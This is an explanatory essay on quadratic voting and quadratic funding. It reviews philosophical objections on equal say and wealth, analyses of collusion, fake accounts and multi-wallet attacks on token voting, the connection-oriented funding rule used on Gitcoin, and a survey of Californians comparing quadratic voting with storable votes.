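How much this is worth depends on the size of the refund. In the row of the table where each poor voter has half a rich voter's stake, suppose rich voters are willing to pay $300 each and poor voters $50. If a vote raises a side's chances by two percentage points, each rich voter buys three votes for $9 and each poor voter buys half a vote for 25 cents. The rich win by 60 votes to 40, and everybody receives a $2 refund. After paying for votes, each poor voter has gained $1.75 but lost an outcome worth $50. In an electorate large enough that a vote has a one in 10,000 chance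 of mattering, the refund would be a two-hundredth of a cent.

The proportion is similar in Posner and Weyl's own illustration, where a man who loses $800 from a project gets back $12 more than he paid for his votes. In 2017, when critics warned that people might put divisive questions on the ballot to collect the refunds, they answered that in a large population the refund would be too small to be worth the trouble. They were right, but a refund that small can't compensate anybody either. Laurence and Sher also note that the money passes from people who care to people who don't, who may be richer.

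### The right to an equal say

Laurence and Sher's second argument would hold even if quadratic voting always chose the better option. Decisions about war, abortion or the tax system involve moral values on which citizens disagree, and the state enforces the result on everyone. For major decisions of this kind, Laurence and Sher propose that democratic legitimacy requires the government to consult its citizens and give them an equal opportunity to influence the result. A lottery would treat citizens equally but fail the first requirement, because it ignores their views.

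They compare two countries that go to war in identical circumstances and for equally good reasons, one after a democratic decision and the other on the orders of an authoritarian government. Citizens of the authoritarian country can complain that nobody asked them, but citizens of the democracy cannot, even if they rightly opposed the war.

If everybody had the same wealth, quadratic voting would meet the requirement. Ann might buy more votes than Bob, but Bob could have bought as many by giving up about as much, so he has no complaint if he chose not to. When Ann is rich and Bob is poor, Bob has to make a larger sacrifice to buy the same number of votes. Laurence and Sher consider a gap so wide that the poor cannot afford to vote at all. The country has then in effect restricted the vote to the rich, which nobody would call legitimate. Smaller gaps cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

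Laurence and Sher use the example of an object that two people own together. One of them says she cares about it more, so she should decide what to do with it. The other can agree that she cares more and still refuse, because they own it equally. Laurence and Sher think citizens have a similar equal claim on public decisions. They do not give this claim absolute priority over welfare, but they think it deserves great weight, particularly since nobody knows which voting rule would produce more welfare.

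A persistent minority could object that majority rule gives it no real opportunity to influence anything. Laurence and Sher accept that this casts some doubt on majority rule. They answer that people choosing a constitution can't tell in advance which groups will be in that position, but can tell that selling votes will disadvantage the poor, who already have less power of other kinds. This is a fair point about the choice between majority rule and the money version of quadratic voting, though it will not satisfy a minority that has already lost for fifty years.

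Weyl asked them why equality should matter so much for public decisions when most people accept that the rich can buy more of nearly everything else. They reply that they are asking for equal authority to decide, which is compatible with an unequal distribution of whatever the decision is about. People at the bottom of an unequal economy can more reasonably accept it if they had an equal part in making its rules.

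Estlund (2000) rejects the requirement, arguing that people who care about the quality of political decisions should not aim to make influence equally available to all. But to use this argument, a defender of the money version would need to show that giving the rich more votes improves decisions. In the two-class case, it makes them worse whenever the two rules disagree and the poor have more at stake in total. Other philosophers go further than Laurence and Sher and hold that citizens should exercise equal influence, not merely have the opportunity to do so. On that view, Ann's extra votes would be a problem even if she and Bob were equally rich.

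Philosophers have also objected to trade in votes for reasons unrelated to wealth. In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) describes three campers who must choose between making fishing rods and making bows. Two prefer fishing rods, but the third pays one of them to vote for bows, and bows win. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the remaining camper has no obligation to accept the result, because the paid camper voted for the option he thought was worse, so the vote did not settle what the three disagreed about.

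Quadratic voting mostly escapes this objection. Voters buy their votes from the state and use them for the option they prefer, and the refund does not depend on how they vote. Posner and Weyl would keep the ban on people buying one another's votes. The remaining objection is what Lippert-Rasmussen calls the plutocracy objection, that the rich will have more opportunity to exercise power.

### Money already in politics

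The rich also have more influence than the poor under majority rule, through lobbying and donations. Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting would reduce this advantage. Campaigns now spend their money on swing voters, who care so little that a few advertisements can change their minds, yet whose votes count in full. Under quadratic voting, these people would buy hardly any votes, so campaigns would turn to passionate voters, who may be more willing to listen to reasons because they are paying for their votes.

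But campaigns would look for people who buy many votes, who might be passionate or merely rich. An advertisement that doubles how much a voter cares doubles the number of votes the voter buys. In the two-class case, it would gain a campaign three times as many votes from a rich voter as from a poor voter with the same stake. The rich could also buy votes on top of lobbying, which would still help them decide what goes on the ballot and how officials word it.

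Laurence and Sher accept that a fall in lobbying would count in favour of quadratic voting, but they want evidence that it would happen. They also set a high bar, because they think an advantage written into the voting rules is worse than a similar one that arises informally. A formal advantage makes it plainer to citizens that society does not care about giving them an equal say. According to *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), the philosopher Niko Kolodny holds instead that informal inequalities of influence are, at least in the first instance, no less threatening to social equality than inequalities in formal procedures. If Kolodny is right, the comparison depends on the total advantage of the rich under each system. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because no country has used the money version.

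A similar dispute concerns ordinary vote markets, in which one citizen pays another for a vote. Freiman, in *Vote Markets*, argues that they would not increase political inequality compared with democracies that lack them. Archer and Wilson, in *Against Vote Markets*, reply that opponents of such markets can accept that private donations and private ownership of media already make democracies less legitimate. On this view, the unfairness of present arrangements is a reason to reform them and does not justify adding another unfair one.

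In their 2017 reply, Posner and Weyl also argued that societies let people become rich partly because the taxes and jobs they generate benefit others. They saw no reason why wealth should not bring influence over some collective decisions too, such as zoning or local public works, even if not over constitutions or redistribution. They added that one person, one vote restricts citizens' freedom by limiting how strongly they can express themselves. Finally, they proposed combining quadratic voting with reforms that would make wealth more equal. Such reforms would help, since every difficulty in this section shrinks as b becomes more similar across voters, but the proposal implies that the money version needs a more equal society before it can work fairly. Posner and Weyl acknowledged that most people were not persuaded.

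### What equal credits change

In 2015, Posner and Weyl offered the credit version to anyone who rejected their other arguments. By 2018, according to Landsburg, Weyl preferred a version that gave every voter perhaps 100 credits a year. Georgescu and colleagues note that with one election and one credit, the credit version is the same as one person, one vote.

Laurence and Sher concluded that the credit version is promising. In their illustration, Bob can no longer complain that votes cost Ann less than they cost him. Citizens now own a collection of objects together, and they can negotiate a division that gives each person more control over what matters most to them without violating anyone's equal claim.

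Credits can also do better on welfare. Suppose that the 20 rich and 80 poor voters each have 100 credits to spend on two issues. Everyone expects the second issue to be as close as the first, and has as much at stake on it as a rich voter has on the first. The rich then cast about seven votes each on the first issue. The poor defeat them if each poor voter's stake is more than about 0.18 of a rich voter's, but the right threshold is 0.25. Mistakes therefore occur only between 0.18 and 0.25, a much smaller range than under majority rule or the money version. This result depends on the second issue, because with a single issue credits give the same result as majority rule.

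Credits also break the tie over transfers. Suppose a tax takes $400 from each of the 20 rich voters and gives $100 to each of the 80 poor. In the money version the vote ties, with $8,000 at stake on each side. With credits, the tax passes by 80 to 20 if everyone spends the same number, and the rich could stop it only if each spent more than sixteen times as many credits as each poor voter. People who want more redistribution may welcome this. But a group of 51 percent could use credits in the same way against the other 49 percent, which is the danger that Posner and Weyl saw in majority rule.

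Giving voters equal credits does not limit the money that people spend before the vote. A donor who cannot buy extra votes can still pay for advertisements to persuade others to spend their credits on the donor's issue, or hire lobbyists to keep a question off the ballot.

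## Organised groups, duplicate accounts and discounts for like-minded voters

Equal credits stop a rich voter from buying more votes than a poor one, but they don't stop voters from acting together, and the rising price of each extra vote gives people a reason to do so. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten people casting one vote each need only 10 credits in total. Anyone who can count on votes from allies, paid voters or fake accounts can therefore get the same influence with fewer credits.

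### What a group gains by acting together

In the money version, suppose ten people would each pay $2,000 to win, and each believes that one more vote raises the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. An extra vote is worth $2 to each of them, so each buys one vote for $1, and the ten cast ten votes. If they agree to act in their joint interest, an extra vote is worth $20 to the group, so each buys ten votes for $100, and they cast 100. Each pays $99 more, and the chance of winning rises by a further nine percentage points, which is worth $180 to each of them. The ten would then outvote 99 opponents who have the same stakes but each act alone.

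In general, m voters who act together cast m times as many votes as they would separately, because each one considers the others' gains as well as their own. If their stakes differ, they should still buy equal numbers of votes, since the same total costs more when it is split unequally.

In the credit version, voters with different priorities gain by coordinating. Suppose two voters with 100 credits each care about different issues. If each spends all their credits on their own issue, each issue gets ten votes. If both instead split their credits evenly between the two issues, each casts 7.07 votes per issue, and each issue gets 14.1. Voters who all care only about the same issue gain nothing by coordinating, because they already spend their whole budget on it.

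This can help small minorities. Suppose that 18 of 100 voters care only about water for their farms and another 18 care only about a special school. The other 64 oppose both and spread their credits evenly over ten issues, so they cast about 202 votes against each. Acting alone, each minority casts 180 votes for its cause and loses. If both minorities split their credits evenly between the two causes, each cause gets about 255 votes and wins.

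A person who pretends to be several people gains in a similar way. In the money version, $100 buys 10 votes through one account, or 20 votes through four accounts that spend $25 each. A fixed sum split equally among n accounts therefore buys √n times as many votes. In the credit version, each false registration comes with its own budget, so a person with n registrations can cast n times as many votes as with one, as under majority rule.

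### Whether majority rule rewards organisation less

In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that quadratic voting makes collusion a bigger problem than it is in ordinary elections. In an ordinary election, a bloc of voters has more reason than a lone voter to turn out and study the question, because it has a better chance of changing the result. Once all its members are sure to vote and know which way, a larger bloc has no further advantage of this kind. Under quadratic voting, the bloc also has a reason to buy more votes, and that reason keeps growing with its size. Hanson later added in a correction that groups of any size can also gain by trading votes among themselves under both rules.

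A reader of the post replied that Hanson had it backwards. The reader argued that people gain more from colluding or from buying votes outside the system as the cost exponent rises, and that majority rule is the case in which the exponent is infinite. The formulas for the cost exponent show that Hanson and the reader were describing different gains. The table gives both gains for a group of ten.

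| Cost exponent k | Ten people with the same aim act jointly: votes multiply by | One person's fixed spending goes through ten people: votes multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Very high | 1 | 10 |

Raising the exponent reduces the reward for solidarity but increases the reward for bribing or inventing voters, so no exponent removes both. Hanson's worry also applies mainly to the version that uses money. With a fixed budget of credits, a bloc can't buy more votes in total, though its members can still trade.

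### How large a conspiracy has to be

Weyl estimated how many colluders it would take to spoil the result. The easiest target is a vote in which one side is well ahead. In the earlier example of such a vote, the leading side's margin settles at about 100 votes, and a lone opponent has to spend about $10,000 to overturn it. Two opponents can do it by buying 50 votes each, at $2,500 per person, and ten can do it by buying ten votes each, at $100 per person. An electorate is much more likely to contain two people who would pay $2,500 each than one who would pay $10,000. For an electorate the size of California's, in which a few people care enormously, Weyl calculates that three to seven colluders would be enough if nobody suspected them. The older scheme of Clarke and Groves fails with two colluders, so quadratic voting is hardly safer by this measure.

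Members may not keep the agreement, however. In the group of ten, a member who buys one vote instead of ten saves $99 and gives up nine votes that are worth only $2 each to that member. This temptation is strong when the two sides are evenly matched but weaker when one side is well ahead, because the conspirators then need each other. If two conspirators need 100 votes to overturn the result and one has bought 50, the other will pay $2,500 for the remaining 50 if the outcome is worth more than that to them. Weyl estimates that even a group whose members had no reason to cheat would need nearly 100 people in the Californian case.

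Voters who suspect a conspiracy may also buy more votes because they expect a closer result, and the conspirators then have to buy more too. Weyl calculates that if voters knew how likely conspiracies were, a conspiracy of the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would raise inefficiency from 0.058 percent to about 0.5 percent. It would take roughly a thousand conspirators to do serious damage.

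These results are more reassuring about secret plots than about unions, churches and trade associations, which have thousands of members and can organise openly. Weyl expects the authorities to notice a large group of colluders. But a union could openly ask its members to buy extra votes out of solidarity unless the law banned such requests, and that ban would be hard to distinguish from a ban on campaigning.

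### Organisations and concentrated interests

Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, argue that the money version would give still more power to interests that are already organised. Their first concern is that voters differ in how much influence they think they have. If taxpayers think a vote is twice as likely to matter as a project's beneficiaries think it is, they can defeat the project whenever its benefits are less than twice its cost. Organisations can create such a gap because they make it easy for their members to get information. Goodman and Porter estimate that a twofold gap wastes 50 cents for every dollar of public spending.

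They also show how a wealthy member can get more votes for the same money by splitting it among a group. Suppose 200 people would each lose $1.01 from a proposal, while one supporter would gain $100 and three others $1 each. Everyone thinks one vote has a one in 25 chance of changing the result. Acting separately, the opponents cast 4.04 votes and the supporters 2.06, so the proposal fails, which is the efficient result. But the $4 that the main supporter would have spent on two votes buys four if each of the four supporters spends $1.

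Goodman and Porter say that the group's four votes, bought for $4, are enough to pass the proposal, but the opponents have 4.04. Their conclusion is still right, because four people acting in their joint interest would spend $17 rather than $4 and buy 2.06 votes each, or about 8.2 in all. The more unequal the stakes within a group, the more it gains from spreading the spending evenly.

A ban on paying for votes would not end this advantage, because money also buys persuasion. Suppose a dollar of advertising brings in 0.05 votes. A supporter with $10,000 to spend could buy 100 votes directly. After the first $100, however, each extra dollar buys less than 0.05 of a vote, so the supporter does better to buy ten votes for $100 and spend the other $9,900 on advertising, which brings in 495 more. Small contributors have no reason to do this, because their first few votes cost less than winning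 the same number through advertising. Campaigns would therefore ask small supporters to vote and rich ones to donate, much as they do now.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They suppose that voting costs $1 in time and trouble, and conclude that the 200 opponents, who each have $1.01 at stake, would still vote under majority rule but would buy almost no votes under quadratic voting. This compares the cost with the whole stake and ignores how unlikely a vote is to change the outcome. With a one in 25 chance of doing so, a vote is worth only 4 cents to each opponent, so a voter who thought only of personal gain would stay at home under either rule.

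Goodman and Porter think quadratic voting would help where people with strong interests now have too little influence, and they give gay rights and rent control as examples. They think it would do harm where such people already have too much, as they believe government contractors and labour unions do. On this view, nobody can say whether quadratic voting improves on majority rule without first judging which interests are already too strong.

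### What a secret ballot can prevent

Weyl's colluders aim to do as well as possible as a group, even if some members pay more than they would have alone. Georgescu and colleagues think few people would agree to that. They look instead for deals that keep every option's vote total the same, with no member paying more and at least one paying less.

In one such deal, opponents agree not to cast votes that would cancel out. Suppose five people plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, where a minus sign means a vote against. The total is 3, and together they would pay 157. If they cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3 and they pay 5.

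In the other kind of deal, people who would vote the same way on each option but care about the options to different degrees swap votes. If Ann casts five votes for one option and one for another, and Bob does the reverse, each pays 26. If each moves one vote to the option the other cares about more, each pays 20, and both options still have six votes. Georgescu and colleagues expect opportunities for such swaps in almost every real election, because people's priorities rarely match exactly.

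Their main remedy is a ballot that leaves voters unable to prove to anyone else how they voted. If one of the two voters who pooled their credits keeps the deal and the other secretly puts all 100 credits on their own issue, the cheat's issue gets 17.1 votes and the honest partner's gets 7.1, which is less than the ten votes it would have had without the deal. Strangers who could not check each other's ballots would have little reason to trust each other, and someone who pays for votes could not tell whether the sellers had voted as agreed.

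Ballot secrecy is less of an obstacle to deals between people who already trust each other. Married couples, close families, and congregations and union branches whose members feel bound by a common decision could make such a deal. People who share an interest but have no contact, such as patients with a rare disease or tenants spread across a state, could not. Goodman and Porter add that postal and internet voting make deals easier to enforce, because a voter can fill in the ballot while someone else watches.

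Deals in large groups can also work when many members cheat. Suppose 100 voters, each with a different priority, agree to cast one vote on every one of their 100 issues. If everyone complies, each issue gets 100 votes instead of the ten that one voter could cast alone. Those who keep the deal still do better than by voting alone, even if only eleven keep it. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, derives the same threshold for people who back one another's projects: a deal among n people benefits those who keep it as long as their share of the group is more than 1/√n.

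Another weakness of the money version is that a bank record of a $100 payment proves that a person bought ten votes, though not for which side. A group whose members all want the same result only needs to check the number. To prevent this, officials would have to hide the payments as well as the ballots, which would make it harder to detect the large purchases that Weyl relies on the authorities to notice.

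Many online communities vote in public. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, cite interview evidence that members of organisations run on blockchains tended to vote with influential members to protect their own reputations. They argue that anyone measuring how widely such an organisation shares power should treat voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc.

### One person with many accounts

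A secret ballot does not stop a person from using several accounts, because that person doesn't need anybody else's cooperation. Weyl estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, one extreme voter would need one or two dozen identities to do serious damage if nobody expected the fraud, and hundreds of thousands if voters did expect it. He thinks the authorities would probably notice even the smaller fraud because of the size of the purchases.

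That defence requires officials who know who the voters are. On most blockchains, anyone can open any number of accounts (wallets) without giving a name. This is a problem for organisations that want to limit large holders' power with the rules described earlier, such as giving a holder of w tokens √w votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule of this kind can work if votes depend only on the balance in each wallet.

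Suppose someone owns 10,000 tokens. Held in one wallet, the tokens give 100 votes, the square root of the balance. If filling a new wallet and voting with it costs one token in fees, the holder does best to open 5,000 wallets, each with one token left after the fee, and cast 5,000 votes. Someone with 20,000 tokens would cast 10,000. Voting power is then proportional to wealth, which the square root was meant to prevent. Quadrupling the fee would halve the votes in both cases but keep them proportional to wealth. Bennett and colleagues prove that the same holds for any rule that gives votes to a wallet of some size, provided each new wallet costs no more than the last.

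They then calculated what an attack would have cost in 50 real votes held by five organisations. On Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching all the votes cast would take about $303 million in tokens if each token carried one vote. Under the square-root rule, it would take about $75,000 spread over many wallets, while the same amount in one wallet would provide only 0.38 percent of the votes needed. The attack would cost about $1,300 under a steeper rule that seems to limit large holders even more, in which votes are the fourth root of the balance.

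These figures assume that the other voters each keep their tokens in one wallet and do not respond to the attack. A visible attack would probably lead more of them to vote, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, but turnout would have to rise enormously to close a several-thousandfold gap.

They conclude that such organisations need to verify that each voter is a distinct person, or to require approval in a second vote that counts each token once. Identity checks can invade privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and an attacker can buy other people's credentials when the prize is large enough. Governments already keep electoral rolls, so using a false identity in a government vote under the credit version would be ordinary voter fraud, with the same effect as under majority rule.

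### Discounting people who are alike

Some designers have tried to remove the advantage of coordination by giving less weight to support from people who are connected. They developed this idea for quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods* as a way to divide money among projects. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. That sum is the number of votes the donations would buy under quadratic voting. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund, but if one person gives $100, the project receives no match.

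The formula is easy to exploit. If two people each give $1,000 to a fake project and split the proceeds, they collect $2,000 in matching funds. An early version of the proposal, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), named collusion and fraud as its central weaknesses and suggested audits and heavy fines for small groups that receive a lot of money. It also acknowledged that a scheme meant to help communities form can't easily punish people for cooperating.

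The match in quadratic funding is a sum over pairs of donors, and each pair who give a and b dollars to the same project adds 2√(ab). In the online post *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested instead multiplying this amount by M/(M + T), where T measures how much the two have given to the same projects and M is a number that the organisers choose. With M at $10, two people who each give $100 to one project add about $18 instead of $200, while two people who each give $1 add $1.82 instead of $2. No pair can add more than $20 at this setting, however much they give.

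Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that this formula did not meet their own definition of resistance to collusion. They also argued for a broader aim than resisting collusion. The proof that quadratic funding works assumes isolated and selfish donors, so ordinary friendship between donors undermines it just as fraud does, and the two are mathematically indistinguishable. The three therefore wanted projects to receive more when people from different groups support them, a principle that Weyl and others call plurality, or cooperation across difference.

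The resulting rule, connection-oriented quadratic funding, starts from a list of groups. Each donor has a total weight of 1, divided among the donor's groups. For every pair of groups, the organisers take the donors who are in the first group but not the second, multiply each donation by the donor's weight in that group, and add up the results. They do the same for donors who are in the second group but not the first. They then multiply the two sums, take the square root and double it. The match is the total over all pairs of groups.

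Suppose a town treats its two neighbourhoods, Hill and River, as groups, and everybody lives in one or the other. Four people give $4 each to a playground, and four others give $4 each to a footbridge.

| Project | Donors | Match under quadratic funding | Match under the connection-oriented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Four from Hill | $48 | $0 |
| Footbridge | Two from Hill, two from River | $48 | $16 |

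Quadratic funding gives each project the same $48 match, because each has six pairs of donors and each pair adds $8. The connection-oriented rule gives the playground no match because nobody from River supports it. Each neighbourhood gives the footbridge $8, so its match is $16, which is twice the square root of 8 × 8.

The same rule can count votes. A project's votes are the square root of the total, donations included, that the funding formula would pay if credits were dollars. If the eight people spend four credits each, quadratic voting gives each project eight votes. The connection-oriented rule gives the footbridge about 5.7 votes and the playground four, so the four Hill residents count as much as one person who spends 16 credits.

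### The crowdfunding study

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the results of quadratic funding on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that had used it since 2018 for open-source software and other public goods. A typical round divides a matching fund of $50,000 to $200,000 among projects that the organisers have vetted.

Miller and colleagues first prove that quadratic funding pays out too much when any donor cares about another donor's benefit. If the fund is fixed, the excess leaves less for other projects. In their example, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that person has many friends who give on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share approaches the entire fund. Miller and colleagues count only what each person gains directly, so the friends' pleasure in helping adds nothing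 to total welfare.

In practice, it was hard to decide which donors belonged together. The platform first looked at public blockchain records of event attendance and club membership, but only about 20 percent of donors had any. It then grouped donors who had given to exactly the same set of projects, but colluders could avoid being grouped together by each adding a small gift to a different set of other projects. Finally, the platform treated every project as a group and assigned donors to the groups of the projects they funded, with weights in proportion to their gifts.

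An earlier formula had a stronger mathematical guarantee against large groups, but so many donors were connected that it gave nearly every project a similar amount. Staff and organisers worried that it no longer picked out the good projects, so the designers gave up the guarantee.

After the new rule became available in late 2023, Gitcoin ran 38 rounds and distributed about $4.5 million. The organisers could choose the old rule, the new one or a blend, and they chose the new rule or a blend in 32 rounds, which distributed about $4 million. Miller and colleagues report an adoption rate of 89 percent, which matches the share of the money. By number of rounds, the rate is 84 percent.

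They also interviewed eight volunteers who had run rounds and were not Gitcoin employees. Six complained that the old rule rewarded popularity, and several called it a "popularity contest". All eight thought the new rule distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since advertising brought in less money and a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match. The researchers left out donors and recipients to avoid bias, so nobody they interviewed spoke for a project that lost money under the new rule. One of the three researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

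Finally, they simulated 25 donors in five groups of five. The new rule came closer to the best possible welfare than quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of concern for others they tested, even when people cared equally about everyone, inside or outside their group. This is evidence that the list of groups need not be exact. But the simulations had only one project and unlimited matching money, so they don't test the complaint that large groups take money from smaller ones.

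### Whether the discount penalises close-knit minorities

One of the eight volunteers pointed out that the rule gives donors less weight for agreeing, even when they reached the same conclusion independently. This happens because the rule defines groups by donations, which look the same whether donors are friends or simply share a judgment.

A reader of Buterin's post made a similar objection about people who always support action on climate change. Buterin conceded that his formula discriminates against genuinely strong preferences more than the original did. But he argued that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they can already cooperate through social pressure or, if they are local or national, through taxes. He added that climate projects would do well because their supporters come from very different backgrounds.

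This is a good answer for funding, because a close-knit congregation can raise money for its own roof. It is much weaker for voting, because a minority can't use social pressure among its own members to win the right to marry or keep a public clinic open. It needs votes for that, and the rule gives it fewer because its members have close ties.

Whether a minority loses depends on how the organisers classify everyone else. In the earlier clinic example, 35 voters each spend 100 credits to keep the clinic open and 65 each spend 25 to close it, so it survives by 350 votes to 325. Under the connection-oriented rule, a side that is divided into G equal groups and spends C credits in total casts √(G × C) votes. If the clinic's 35 supporters all belong to one group, they cast about 59 votes.

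| Groups among the 65 opponents | Votes to close the clinic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Clinic stays open |
| 2 | 57 | Clinic stays open |
| 3 | 70 | Clinic closes |
| 5 | 90 | Clinic closes |

The discount takes more weight from larger groups, so it helps the minority if its opponents count as one group. If they count as three or more groups, the clinic closes under the discount, even though nobody has changed their views or how they spend their credits. A persistent minority could therefore gain from the rule when the majority is uniform, but would lose when the majority is spread across many clubs, workplaces and neighbourhoods.

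The organisers choose which ties between voters lead to a discount, and each choice favours different people. Miller and colleagues suggest using departments in a firm, and neighbourhoods or tax brackets in a city. If landlords once refused to rent to a minority outside one district, members of that minority may still live close together while working all over the city. Their votes would then be reduced by a neighbourhood discount but not by a workplace one. A discount by tax bracket would weaken the rich when they vote as a class, but it would also weaken the poor. The Plurality Network, a volunteer group that has built a tool for such votes, discounts by workplace and, as a playful start, by political ideology in the video game Civilization VI. Each community can add other ties, such as geography.

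Miller and colleagues hold that no algorithm is neutral, so designers should choose their moral assumptions deliberately. Their own choice was plurality. A town could avoid making the choice itself by asking residents to name their own groups, but residents would then have a reason to give false answers, a problem Miller and colleagues leave for future work. In the clinic vote, the 65 opponents could reduce the discount on their votes just by describing themselves as three groups instead of one.

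## What surveys, simulations and real votes show

The clinic vote, like most examples so far, rests on an assumption about how people divide their credits. Researchers have asked thousands of people to fill in quadratic ballots on real policies, and a few legislatures, cities and online organisations have used such ballots to make or guide decisions. Casella and Sanchez came closest to measuring how often a minority would win and whether its victories would do more good than harm. They surveyed Californians and compared quadratic voting with an older rule called storable votes.

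### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. In the version for large electorates, everyone gets one regular vote on each issue and a single bonus vote to add to any issue they choose. Suppose 40 of 100 voters support a measure and all add their bonus vote, giving it 80 votes. The 60 opponents cast 60 regular votes, so the minority wins if fewer than 20 opponents add a bonus vote. A minority of less than a third can never win, because twice its votes is still fewer than the opponents' regular votes. The credit version of quadratic voting has no such minimum, since opponents who care more about other issues may cast no votes on this one.

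*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) examines persistent minorities under a similar rule, in which each voter has a stock of votes to spend over a series of decisions. By saving votes for the issues it cares about most, the minority can win occasionally. The majority usually has enough votes to stop it, so the minority wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. Total welfare then rises, or falls only slightly, compared with majority rule. In the paper's laboratory experiments, the number of minority victories and the earnings of both groups matched the theory.

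In other experiments on storable votes, summarised in Columbia University's *Storable votes*, participants did not work out the best strategy. But they cast more votes when they cared more, which brought total earnings close to the theoretical prediction. The experimenters decided how much each participant had at stake, so the results don't show how preferences are spread in a real electorate.

### Four Californian propositions

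In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about four propositions that might be on the state's November ballot. The first would bring back bilingual classes in public schools. The second would require state law enforcement officials to check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. The third would raise the experience teachers need for tenure from two years to five, and the fourth would require a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

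Each person said how they would vote and then divided 100 points among the four propositions according to how much each mattered to them. Casella and Sanchez used these points to measure welfare. They then randomly gave each person either a storable-votes ballot or a simplified quadratic one. To make the choices matter, they promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed. After they removed people who failed an attention check, did not finish or wasted their vote, 306 remained in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic group.

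Casella and Sanchez's quadratic ballot offered four choices, distinguished by colour. Voting on fewer propositions gave a person heavier votes but less total weight. The weights roughly followed the quadratic rule, under which each vote uses credits equal to the square of its weight. Under the exact rule, a person with four credits could cast four votes of weight 1, three of 1.15, two of 1.41 or one of 2.

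| Ballot | Propositions voted on | Weight of each vote | Share who chose it | Share that theory advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 9% | 13% |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 16% | 28% |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 35% | 35% |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 40% | 24% |

Both new rules chose the same side as majority rule on all four propositions. The immigration proposition came closest to a different outcome. In the quadratic group, 136 people opposed it and 130 supported it, and it lost the quadratic ballot by 124.6 votes to 124.4.

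### Ten thousand simulated elections

Each group produced only one result, because a person's choices on the four propositions depend on each other. Casella and Sanchez simulated elections to see what might have happened with slightly different electorates. For the quadratic group, they made 313 random draws from the original 313 people, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated this 10,000 times and did the same for the storable-votes group.

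Casella and Sanchez ran the simulations under four assumptions about behaviour. People either voted as they had in the survey, followed a statistical model of the survey's voters, voted according to theory, or mixed theory-based voting with random choices. They also pooled the two groups to compare the rules on the same people, but had to drop the first assumption there because nobody had filled in both ballots.

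The table gives averages over these assumptions. On the welfare scale, 0 percent is the result of deciding every proposition by coin toss, and 100 percent is the result of always choosing the side with more points.

| Result | Quadratic group | Storable-votes group | Pooled, quadratic | Pooled, storable votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections with at least one minority victory | 30% | 35% | 34% | 18% |
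| Share of the possible welfare gain | 98% | 85% | 97% | 94% |
| Same share under majority rule | 94% | 71% | 89% | 89% |
| Elections with a minority victory that lost welfare | 31% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

Majority rule already did well in the quadratic group, so there was little left to gain. Quadratic voting achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain when the simulated people voted as they had in the survey. But 31 percent of the elections with a minority victory, or about 9 percent of all the simulated elections, produced less welfare than majority rule would have. Average welfare still rose, though none of the differences in average welfare between the rules is statistically significant.

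Majority rule did much worse in the storable-votes group because of chance in the sampling. Supporters of the immigration proposition gave it 4,340 points and opponents gave it 3,468, but the supporters lost by 125 people to 129. Bonus votes made the mistake worse, because several opponents who cared more about another proposition still put their bonus vote on immigration, while several supporters who cared most about immigration put theirs elsewhere. The two samples had similar preferences overall, so the pooled figures are the fairer comparison.

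In the pooled data, quadratic voting produced nearly twice as many minority victories as storable votes, but many of the extra victories brought only small gains in welfare. Part of the difference arises because, under storable votes, everyone with an opinion also casts one regular vote on each proposition. When Casella and Sanchez added regular votes to the quadratic ballot, the share of elections in the quadratic group with a minority victory fell from 30 to 19 percent, and the share of those that lost welfare fell from 31 to 18 percent. The average welfare gain hardly changed.

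Regular votes helped because people concentrated their voting power too much. Forty percent chose the single red vote, while in theory it was the best choice for only 24 percent, given the points they had assigned. When the simulated voters followed the theory, 14 percent of the elections with a minority victory lost welfare, compared with 36 percent when they voted as they had in the survey. The theory assumes that people think a vote is equally likely to matter on every proposition, so some people who chose red may have had a reason to depart from it. However, the statistical model suggests that about half of the ballot choices did not follow any consistent rule based on the points. When the simulated voters chose their ballot and propositions at random, average welfare was the same as under majority rule.

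### How far the Californian results reach

The measure of welfare is the weakest part of the study. People reported how important each proposition was to them, with no reward for honesty. Everyone also had the same 100 points to do this, so the simulations can't test the credit version's main weakness, which is that people with more at stake on everything get no extra credits.

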